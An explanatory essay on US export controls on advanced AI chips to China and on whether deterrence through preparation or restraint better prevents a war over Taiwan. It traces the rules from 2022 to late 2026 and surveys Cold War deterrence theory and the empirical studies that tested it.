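# Deterrence through preparedness and the case for AI export controls against China

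## The US limits on AI chips for China

The United States forbids companies to sell the most capable AI chips to China without a government licence. This rule is an export control, a legal limit on sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain places or users. The government introduced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Most revisions tightened the controls, but one loosened them for one class of chip.

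Supporters often defend the controls as deterrence, which means persuading another state not to attack by making it expect to be worse off if it does. They usually have in mind a Chinese attack on Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its own. Critics doubt that the controls make such a war less likely, and some think restraint, which means giving up an available advantage to reduce the other side's fear, would do more to prevent it.

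### Chips, compute and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. An ordinary computer processor works through a few streams of instructions at a time, while an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. This suits neural networks, because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The chip also has to fetch numbers quickly from its memory, and because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, it has to exchange results quickly with other chips. The export rules have at various times limited calculation speed, memory speed and the speed of connections between chips.

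Compute is the amount of calculation available for training and running models. A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more data, test more ideas, and serve more users or run more AI agents. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so compute alone does not determine how good a model will be, but a developer with less of it than a similarly skilled rival is at a serious disadvantage. Compute is also the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to control, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas ideas and code can cross borders in seconds.

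Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips but has no factories of its own. Its H200 belongs to the generation before its Blackwell chips. AMD, also American, sells chips that compete with both. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of these designs, and the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The factories depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States make other essential equipment. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC, but the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine there.

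Most of this chain lies outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain US technology or software. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a dealer sells from Singapore can therefore still need a US licence.

### How licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lists items by their technical characteristics and specifies the destinations and users for which exporters need a licence. Exporters apply to BIS, which decides on applications together with other departments.

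A separate review policy sets out how officials judge licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve, which in practice comes close to a ban. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. A chip moved from the first policy to the second still needs a licence. Sales are not guaranteed, because officials can still refuse or attach conditions that neither seller nor buyer will accept.

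BIS can privately "inform" a company that a particular export now needs a licence, without publishing a rule, and it has done so fairly regularly for chip and equipment sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The rule of 7 October 2022 required licences to export chips to China if they exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. It also restricted the supply of equipment and American expertise to China's most advanced chip factories. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links that kept them outside the rule.

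BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 by replacing the link-speed test with a new main measure, "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 2023 limit was 4,800, with a lower limit for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The same rule extended licensing to several dozen more countries, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits, the H20, which had low processing performance but strong memory. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and in July it said it would grant such licences.

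In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much wider measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system, with close allies largely free to buy chips, most other countries under quantity limits, and China still shut out. It also put controls on certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. American companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but for a year and a half it did not formally repeal the text. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the confusion that followed. Parts of the abandoned rule had restated older guidance, and it was unclear which parts still applied. The firm sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter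 controls, pursued "in fits and starts".

### The opening for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the rule on 15 January 2026, moving the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

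A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, both just above the figures for AMD's MI325X. It must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that the order will not delay supply to American customers or use up factory capacity they need. The seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of the product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely.

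The opening is narrower than the headlines suggested, because it applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Applications to send an H200 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, or to re-export one to China from a third country, still face a presumption of denial. BIS expected only about a hundred more applications a year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026, though the company still earned $2.4 billion in a single quarter from less advanced chips sold in China.

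### Renting instead of buying

All these rules dealt with where a chip goes and who receives it. They did not prevent remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without importing or owning any.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, targets that practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million at one data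 centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster compared with those used to train leading models.

If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of shops and social media. It is less settled how the government will treat past rentals, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier deals contestable. Anyone may comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise the text.

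The November rule does several other things:

- It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as carrying a high risk of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden user through intermediaries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- It makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced design as harmless when the designer comes from a restricted country, so that Chinese firms have fewer ways of getting AI chips made abroad.
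- It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 told agencies to swap the terms. An "SI semiconductor" is simply an AI chip. The rule does not concern superintelligence as most writing on AI uses the word, to mean a system far more capable than any human. The wording also came from an unusual source. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau.

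### The bills in Congress

BIS can rewrite its own rules, and many in Congress want to limit its freedom to do so. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two more bills were soon taking the same route, and China objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The defence bill is a useful way to pass such measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The package gained momentum in early December, when criticism from both parties over Nvidia's compliance with export law led lawmakers to support it, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

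The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also require a licence for remote access. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Faisal reports that it would give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line, and would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China. An earlier draft banned such servicing outright. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), says the softened act would still stop exports of several critical tools that suppliers may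 now sell to China.

For Blackwell chips, the change would mostly affect who decides whether they can be sold to China. A standard Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far over the January limit, so an application to sell one to China already faces a presumption of denial. An administration can relax that policy with a new rule, as it did for the H200, but it could not override a statute that way. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the chip measures. The House could vote on the bill within days, but it was not yet law.

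### A licence for using a model

For eighteen days in 2026, the government applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the reason for the order to be a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It did not think this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

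The government did not publish the order. Just Security says it was most likely based on the power to "inform" a company privately, and calls the breadth of that power's use here unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export powers of this kind. A Commerce Department letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let listed organisations have access to Mythos 5 again without a licence. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and deal with them, according to DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

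This episode had little to do with China in particular, since the order treated British and Chinese users alike. But it shows how quickly the US government can extend the same legal power from hardware to software. Now that the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights is gone, no standing rule specifically covers frontier models, but the government can still send another such letter.

Chip controls are therefore the lasting part of the policy, and the part that the deterrence argument has to justify. The first step of that argument is that preparing for war lowers the risk of war more than restraint does. The second is that this justifies the controls. A person can accept the first step and still reject the second.

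## How preparing for war might prevent it or provoke it

Preparedness means trying to prevent a war by building the forces, industry, alliances and technology needed to fight one. A rival that sees these preparations may decide that attacking is no longer worthwhile, or it may conclude that it is the next target and should attack while it still can. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about which reaction to expect, and people debating AI chips take most of their vocabulary from those strategists.

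### What deterrence is and is not

Deterrence persuades a state that it is better off not attacking, even though it still could. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita quotes the American political scientist Glenn Snyder's distinction between deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions, and defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. The same weapons often serve both purposes, but a secret missile shield would defend a city without deterring anyone, and convincing dummy missiles might deter an attack they could do nothing to stop.

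Deterrence also differs from making a rival do something, which the economist Thomas Schelling called "compellence". Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* that a state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, forever if need be. To compel, it has to start something painful and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it needs a deadline and a clear demand. A demand to "go back", unlike "stop where you are", leaves unclear how far. In one of Schelling's examples, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy in June 1945, against the wishes of their allies, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. The message worked because the French depended completely on those supplies.

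A state can deter a rival without being stronger. In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the Western powers stayed out. Schelling thinks they judged the Soviet Union strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk. He does not think they expected to lose a wider war, or to suffer more in one than the Soviet Union would. Dominance, the ability to prevail over a rival in most contests, may help a state to deter, but it is a separate and more expensive goal.

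The most important distinction for export controls is between deterring a rival and taking away its means to attack. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling classifies disarming an enemy, confining it and denying it access as brute force, which works whatever the enemy wants. In his example, a jail meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while a jail meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when few people have to go there. *Coercing Fluently*, a US military monograph, makes the same distinction between eliminating an enemy's choice and bargaining so that the enemy chooses to cooperate.

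The US chip controls look more like confinement. They apply today, whatever China plans to do about Taiwan, and the rules contain no offer to lift them if it leaves the island alone. The controls could still deter an invasion if they limit China's forces enough that its leaders expect to fail, but supporters who call the controls deterrence have to show this.

### Denial and punishment

Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the attacker afterward whether or not the attack succeeds. The "porcupine strategy" that the United States urges on Taiwan is denial. Charles Glaser (2025), a political scientist, describes it as a shift to smaller, mobile weapons that would survive the first strikes, make the island harder to conquer and at least give American forces time to arrive. Economic sanctions or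 nuclear retaliation after an invasion would be punishment.

Yamashita, drawing on Snyder, compares how deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial look to a would-be attacker. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but the attacker may doubt that the defender would carry it out, because doing so would invite the same in return. The damage is also hard to estimate in advance. Denial threatens less damage but is much more certain, since troops who come under attack will usually fight back, and an attacker can learn a good deal about them from public information. The two overlap in practice, as Snyder conceded, since even a defence that fails can punish the attacker by sinking many ships.

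Snyder also saw that nuclear weapons could make smaller wars easier to start. If two powers can each destroy the other no matter who strikes first, neither will readily start a nuclear war, so both can take more risks in smaller conflicts. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. It worried Western Europeans during the Cold War, because their armies were weaker than the Soviet Union's and they doubted that an American president would risk American cities for theirs. The same doubt applies to Taiwan, which is one reason so much of the argument about deterring China concerns conventional forces, technology and trade.

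### Making a threat believable

Schelling wrote in the 1960s that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. A threat to fight for another country's territory is harder to make believable than a threat to fight for one's own. It is harder still for Taiwan than it was for France, because the United States has not promised to fight for Taiwan. Glaser describes the American commitment as ambiguous, leaving open whether and how the United States would respond to an attack.

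The review article *Deterrence theory* (2010) illustrates the difficulty with a simple game. A challenger either leaves things as they are or attacks. If it attacks, the defender either gives in or fights. If both sides regard war as the worst outcome, the defender does better by giving in once attacked. The challenger can foresee this, so it attacks despite the defender's threat to fight.

One solution is for the defender to remove its own option of giving in. Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the mainland. They could hardly have withdrawn under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and, Schelling thought, would probably have forced the United States to help them. American troops stationed on an ally's border as a "tripwire" work similarly. There may be too few to stop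 an invasion, but an invader cannot avoid killing them. Schelling's other solution was for the defender to take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody chooses. *Deterrence theory* is sceptical of this solution because historians have found little evidence that events ran out of control in 1914, the usual example of such a war.

The article favors a plainer account by Frank Zagare, a political scientist, and Marc Kilgour, a mathematician. In their view, a threat is credible when the defender would rather fight than give in, and not every state would. A government cannot control some of its preferences, such as how much it cares about a distant island. But a defender that expects to hold out has more reason to fight than one that expects to be overrun, so military preparation can make a threat more credible as well as more painful if carried out.

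Even a believable threat covers only what it clearly forbids. Schelling compares the problem to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about, without obviously disobeying at any point. He calls this "salami tactics" because the rival takes one thin slice at a time. A blockade gives a rival the same advantage. It does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, and it leaves the other side to decide whether to start shooting. Preparations that would defeat a landing on Taiwan's beaches may therefore do little to deter a gradual blockade.

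### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat gives the other side a reason to behave only if behaving will spare it. "One more step and I shoot" works because it implies "and if you stop, I won't". That second part is an assurance, a credible promise that a state will not be harmed if it does not attack. In ordinary deterrence the assurance is often unstated, and each year of peace confirms it. In Schelling's view, this is why Western governments forget that they are giving one. The assurance matters most when a rival suspects it will be attacked whatever it does. A threat then makes things worse, because the rival gains nothing by waiting and may gain by striking first.

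In 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund proposed that the United States give China an explicit assurance about Taiwan. As long as China refrains from force, "Washington will not support the island's independence" or return to its old defence treaty with Taipei (quoted in Taipei Times, 2023). This is an assurance rather than a concession because China would forfeit the promise by attacking.

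Beijing might not believe a US president's promise. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. The promise may not outlast the next election, while weapons and factories built in the meantime will still be there.

### When a state attacks

A short inequality brings these ideas together. Suppose a government is considering a war for a prize worth V to it. It puts its chance of winning at p, and it expects the war to cost C whether it wins or loses. Attacking is then worth pV − C on average. Not attacking is worth S, the value of peace, which covers everything the government expects to have if it does not attack, including trade and its future security. It attacks if

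**pV − C > S**

Suppose V is 100, C is 40 and S is 10, in whatever units the government uses to compare them. Attacking is worthwhile if 100p − 40 is more than 10, which means p is above 0.5.

| Situation | p | Value of attacking | Value of peace | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | Attacks |
| Preparation, with peace as good as before | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | Stays at peace |
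| Preparation that makes peace look worse | 0.4 | 0 | −5 | Attacks |

The middle row shows the case for preparedness. The defender has cut the rival's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4, so the rival no longer finds an attack worthwhile. In the bottom row the rival's chance is also 0.4, but it has concluded that the defender will use its new strength to coerce it later. It now expects so little from peace that it attacks at odds it would otherwise have refused. If it also expects those odds to get worse each year, it has a motive for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

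In that bottom row the rival would have attacked without any preparation too, so preparation only failed to prevent the war. Preparation can also cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a rival that starts with a 0.45 chance of winning values attacking at 5 and peace at 10, so it does not attack. The defender then prepares, which lowers the rival's chance of winning, p, to 0.4 and the value it places on peace, S, to −5. An attack is now worth 0 to the rival, which is more than peace is worth, so it goes to war even though its chance of winning has fallen.

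At p = 0.4, with the other numbers unchanged, the rival stays at peace as long as S does not fall below 0. The preparation can therefore cause enough alarm to take up to ten points off the value of peace and still deter. Preparations always cause some alarm, but they still deter as long as the improved odds make up for it.

Denial works by lowering p, punishment by raising C, and assurance by keeping S up. Credibility affects C, because a rival will discount a punishment it does not expect. If the rival expects a harm of 20 from the fighting alone, and sees an even chance of a punishment that would add another 40, then C is 40. If it comes to think the chance is only one in four, C drops to 30 and an attack is worthwhile at any p above 0.4. A harm that the rival will suffer equally whether it attacks or not does not affect its choice, since it makes both options worse by the same amount.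 An embargo can be such a harm, if a war would neither lift nor tighten it.

Many versions of deterrence theory leave out S, how well the rival expects to fare if it stays at peace. For example, Yamashita reproduces a formula from the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when the chance of retaliation, times the damage it would do, exceeds the chance of no retaliation, times the gain from attacking. Anyone who reasons this way will consider how preparing for war changes what the rival expects from attacking, but will overlook how it changes what the rival expects from peace.

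Nobody can measure p, V, C or S for a real government, and all four depend on what its leaders believe. But the inequality does not require those leaders to be calm or calculating. As *Deterrence theory* notes, "rational" in such models means only that people choose the option they prefer, given the situation as they see it. Fear, pride and bad information can affect both their preferences and how they see the situation.

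### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis, who also wrote the 1978 article, set out two accounts of how states go to war without intending to. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the two as similar in form but opposite in substance. In both, a government follows a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply.

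In the deterrence model, a government's mistake is to make concessions to an aggressive rival in the hope of satisfying it. The rival takes them as weakness, raises its demands and eventually goes too far. The remedy is to show strength early, which in the inequality means keeping p low and C high.

In the spiral model, the mistake is being too harsh. A government arms or issues threats to make its rival back down, but the rival is frightened rather than greedy. The rival takes this as proof of hostile plans and arms in turn, which convinces the first government that it was right to worry. With each round, both expect less from peace. The remedy is to calm the rival, which means raising S.

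A state can also end up in a spiral without misjudging anyone. A second MIT OpenCourseWare handout uses "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treats separately the tragic conflicts that arise from real competition for security. Better diplomacy and clearer messages may help when the cause is misperception, but they do less when the competition is real, because each side already understands the other's weapons.

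### The security dilemma

The tragic kind of spiral comes from the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. A navy strong enough to protect a country's own shipping, however, is also strong enough to blockade other countries. Before the First World War the British complained, largely correctly, that Germany's growing fleet could only be meant for use against them, but they gave less thought to what their own fleet could do to German trade and colonies.

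Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether states can tell defensive arms and policies from offensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without threatening anyone, and a neighbour that starts buying offensive arms reveals its aggressive intent. The second is whether attack or defence has the advantage, both in cost (whether it takes more than a dollar to offset a dollar of the other side's attacking forces) and in timing (whether it is better to strike first or to wait).

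| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises tempt both sides to strike first | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often find levels of arms that suit both |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; an aggressor's purchases give some warning | Doubly stable |

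Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, largely because its leaders expected quick and decisive offensives, and each side thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had known this, Jervis writes, they would have run for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

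His example of telling weapons apart comes from the nuclear forces of the 1970s. Land-based missiles could destroy either cities or the other side's missiles, so each side had to worry about how many the other was building. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit most military targets and were no use for finding other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. Anti-submarine warfare did threaten that ability, and a state that wanted to look peaceful could hold back on it.

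By these tests, some preparations for a war over Taiwan are much less alarming than others. Sea mines and short-range anti-ship missiles can sink an invasion fleet but cannot conquer any part of China, and an invader has to cross a strait more than a hundred kilometres wide to reach them. Long-range missiles that could hit bases and command centres on the mainland are more alarming because they would be equally useful for an American first strike. Computing power is even harder to classify, because a cluster of AI chips may be used for drug design one month and for finding submarines the next, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

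### Restraint and coexistence

Restraint means forgoing a military or technological advantage to reduce a rival's fear. A state that does this gives up something that might have lowered p or raised C, and hopes instead to raise S by leading the rival to expect more from peace.

Cold War strategists took this idea seriously. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American defence analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened silos, even though this would make them harder for America to destroy. Soviet leaders who trusted their missiles to survive would have less reason to fire them early in a crisis. But Jervis also saw that a rival that feels safer is harder to coerce and may rely on that safety to commit other hostile acts.

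Officials often fail to consider restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, compared what would happen if Britain, Russia, or both built a railway in the borderlands of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommended building, because having both railways would leave Britain no worse off than before, while having only the Russian one would leave it much worse off. It never mentioned the possibility of neither side building.

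Coexistence is a lasting settlement in which rivals accept each other's survival and limit how they compete. They can still dislike and spy on each other and keep large armies. Coexistence is broader than restraint and requires both sides, whereas a state can practise restraint alone for a year and stop if it gets nothing back. Jervis suggests making such settlements easier to reach by using inspections, which give warning if the other side cheats, and by splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other breaks its word.

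Restraint differs from appeasement and disarmament, though its critics often equate it with them. Appeasement means giving a rival something it demands, usually at someone else's expense, in the hope of satisfying it. The United States would be appeasing China if it pressed Taiwan to accept rule from Beijing, whereas declining to build a particular weapon would be restraint, because it would give China nothing that China claims. Disarmament means cutting or abolishing weapons, for whatever reason. Restraint may involve some of that, but a very well-armed state can practise it by leaving one especially frightening capability unbuilt.

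Retrenchment, or pulling back from commitments abroad, is different again. Experts who discussed US policy on Taiwan for Brookings (2026) agreed that it has to change but disagreed about how much and in which direction. Some favoured retrenchment because they think America's capacity to deter China is eroding. A state that drops a commitment because it can no longer sustain it is conserving its resources. Its rival may feel safer, but it may also conclude that it can now win.

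### Greedy or afraid

Which policy prevents war depends on why the rival might start one. What this literature calls a greedy state wants to change things for reasons other than its own safety, such as territory, prestige or ideology. A frightened state may want the same territory, but its aim is to keep what it has, and it would fight because it expects to lose it.

Using the base numbers, suppose both kinds of rival value the prize at 100 and put the cost of war at 40. The greedy rival values peace at 10 whatever the defender does. The frightened rival values peace at 25 if the defender holds back, at −5 if the defender prepares without reassuring it, and at 10 if the defender prepares and reassures it.

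| Defender's policy | Value of attacking | Greedy rival | Frightened rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares (p = 0.4) | 0 | Stays at peace | Attacks |
| Holds back (p = 0.6) | 20 | Attacks | Stays at peace |
| Prepares and reassures (p = 0.4) | 0 | Stays at peace | Stays at peace |

Few people dispute in principle that the bottom row is the one to aim for, but they disagree about which column China belongs in. Bonnie Glaser and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2024 that Washington and Taipei were doing too little to reassure Beijing. *Scared Strait* (Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher, 2024) replied that deterrence does need assurances as well as threats, but denied that the situation in the Taiwan Strait is a security dilemma. If this is right, the danger comes from what China wants rather than what it fears, and more reassurance would achieve little.

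It is hard to tell whether a state is greedy or frightened, because a greedy government has every reason to say that it is afraid, and a frightened one may buy the same weapons. Governments also tend to forget how they look to other states. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of aggressive intent. Governments can just as easily make the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and the political scientist Robert Jervis counts their policy among the things that helped destroy Europe.

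The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have both studied how a state might learn its rival's motives or reveal its own. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd proposes the costly signal, a gesture that a greedy state would be unwilling to fake. Promises prove little because a greedy state can easily make them too. Giving up weapons that would be valuable in a war of conquest proves more, because a state planning such a war would want to keep them. The gesture has to be large enough to be convincing but small enough that the sender survives if the other side turns out to be greedy. A state with a comfortable margin of safety can therefore make larger gestures than one that a single mistake could destroy.

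In the example, preparing by mistake does less harm than holding back by mistake. A defender that prepares against a frightened rival may provoke a needless war, but it would win that war six times out of ten. A defender that holds back against a greedy rival also ends up at war, and loses six times out of ten. This is a reason to lean towards preparation when in doubt. The argument is weaker if the war could turn nuclear, because winning would then be worth much less, and weaker still if the rival was never likely to attack.

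China may well be both greedy and fearful. Its claim to Taiwan is a demand to change how the island is governed, which is greedy in the technical sense, and its leaders may also fear what a stronger United States would do to them. Jervis says something similar about whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to protect a weakening ally. He finds the question partly misleading, since German leaders saw war as the best way to do both. Against a rival with mixed motives, a defender needs to know how much each measure reduces the rival's expected gains from attacking and how much it reduces the value of peace to the rival. Sea mines around Taiwan do well on that test because they threaten an invasion and very little else. A measure that holds back a rival's whole economy or its science has to reduce the gains from war by much more to make an attack less likely.

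## What past conflicts show about preparation and restraint

Political scientists have spent half a century testing rival claims about preparation and restraint by listing threats, arms races and alliances going back to 1816 and checking how often war followed. Their results conflict, partly because governments arm, sign treaties and issue warnings when they already see trouble coming. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the preparation from the effect of the danger that prompted it, and nobody has fully managed to do so.

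### Counting the threats that worked

Much of this work concerns extended deterrence, in which one state tries to protect another. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Huth and Russett studied 54 cases between 1900 and 1980. Defenders did better when the local military balance favoured them and when they had close economic and political ties to the threatened state. A formal alliance made no consistent difference, and neither did the overall strategic balance, which suggests that attackers cared more about the forces that could reach the battlefield than about total power.

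In a later version of their list, Huth and Russett counted 34 deterrence successes in 58 cases, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, two critics of deterrence theory, reviewed most of the same history, accepted only ten cases as genuine tests, and found at most two successes among them.

Fearon points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) that Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on what deterrence meant, but not on how to tell whether a government had really intended to attack. Huth and Russett went by behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted stronger historical evidence of serious intent, and dropped a case if they could not find it. They left out the 1911 crisis over Morocco because they thought Germany had never seriously considered attacking France, and Iraq's 1961 threat to Kuwait because it was probably a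 bluff. The one case they counted as a solid deterrence success came in 1964, when the United States warned Turkey not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett replied that even this case did not fit the definition of deterrence, since Washington had threatened to suspend aid rather than to fight.

Lebow concludes that deterrence is an inherently flawed strategy and that refining the theory will not help. But the standard he and Stein applied may be too strict. Fearon notes that a state that can frighten a small neighbour into giving up territory need not plan an invasion. A third country's warning may save the neighbour from giving anything up, but a researcher who counts only planned invasions would not count that as a success for deterrence.

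### Why deterrence looks weak in crises

Fearon's larger point is that a list of crises can contain only attempts at immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a state that has already made a threat. General deterrence keeps a state from making a threat, so when it works there is no crisis to list.

Suppose 100 states each want to seize some territory. Eighty are opportunists hoping for an easy gain, and 20 are determined enough to accept a serious risk of war. If the defender looks weak, all 100 make threats. The defender then mobilises, and 60 of the opportunists and 4 of the determined states back down. If the defender looks strong, only the 20 determined states make threats, and 6 of them back down.

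| | Defender looks weak | Defender looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| States that start a crisis | 100 | 20 |
| States that then back down | 64 | 6 |
| States that attack | 36 | 14 |
| Success rate in crises | 64% | 30% |
| Share of all 100 states that never attack | 64% | 86% |

Strength cut the number of attacks from 36 to 14 and made the determined states slightly more likely to back down. The success rate in crises fell because the states that were easiest to deter were no longer in them. A researcher who looked only at crises would wrongly conclude that strength makes deterrence fail.

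Fearon thinks Lebow and Stein produced this effect unintentionally. They kept only cases in which both sides' threats were believable, and a challenger who goes ahead against a believable threat is usually determined.

Germany yielded to an American threat in 1903 but defied a more believable Russian one in 1914, because it cared much less about Venezuela than about supporting Austria. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, having concluded that the United States was very unlikely to resist. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated warships in the Caribbean and issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although it had little reason to think Roosevelt would go to war. In July 1914 Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg apparently thought there was at least an even chance that Russia would intervene if Austria attacked Serbia, and he backed Austria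 anyway. When Russia mobilised, German leaders believed that it would fight, but they had already accepted that risk.

*Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents a newer set of cases, from 1895 to 1985, that accounts for selection bias and treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. In these cases, alliances predict behaviour more reliably than earlier work had assumed. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some signs that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, when neither side yet knows the other's red lines. If so, measures that prevent crises are especially valuable, but crisis data provide the least evidence about them.

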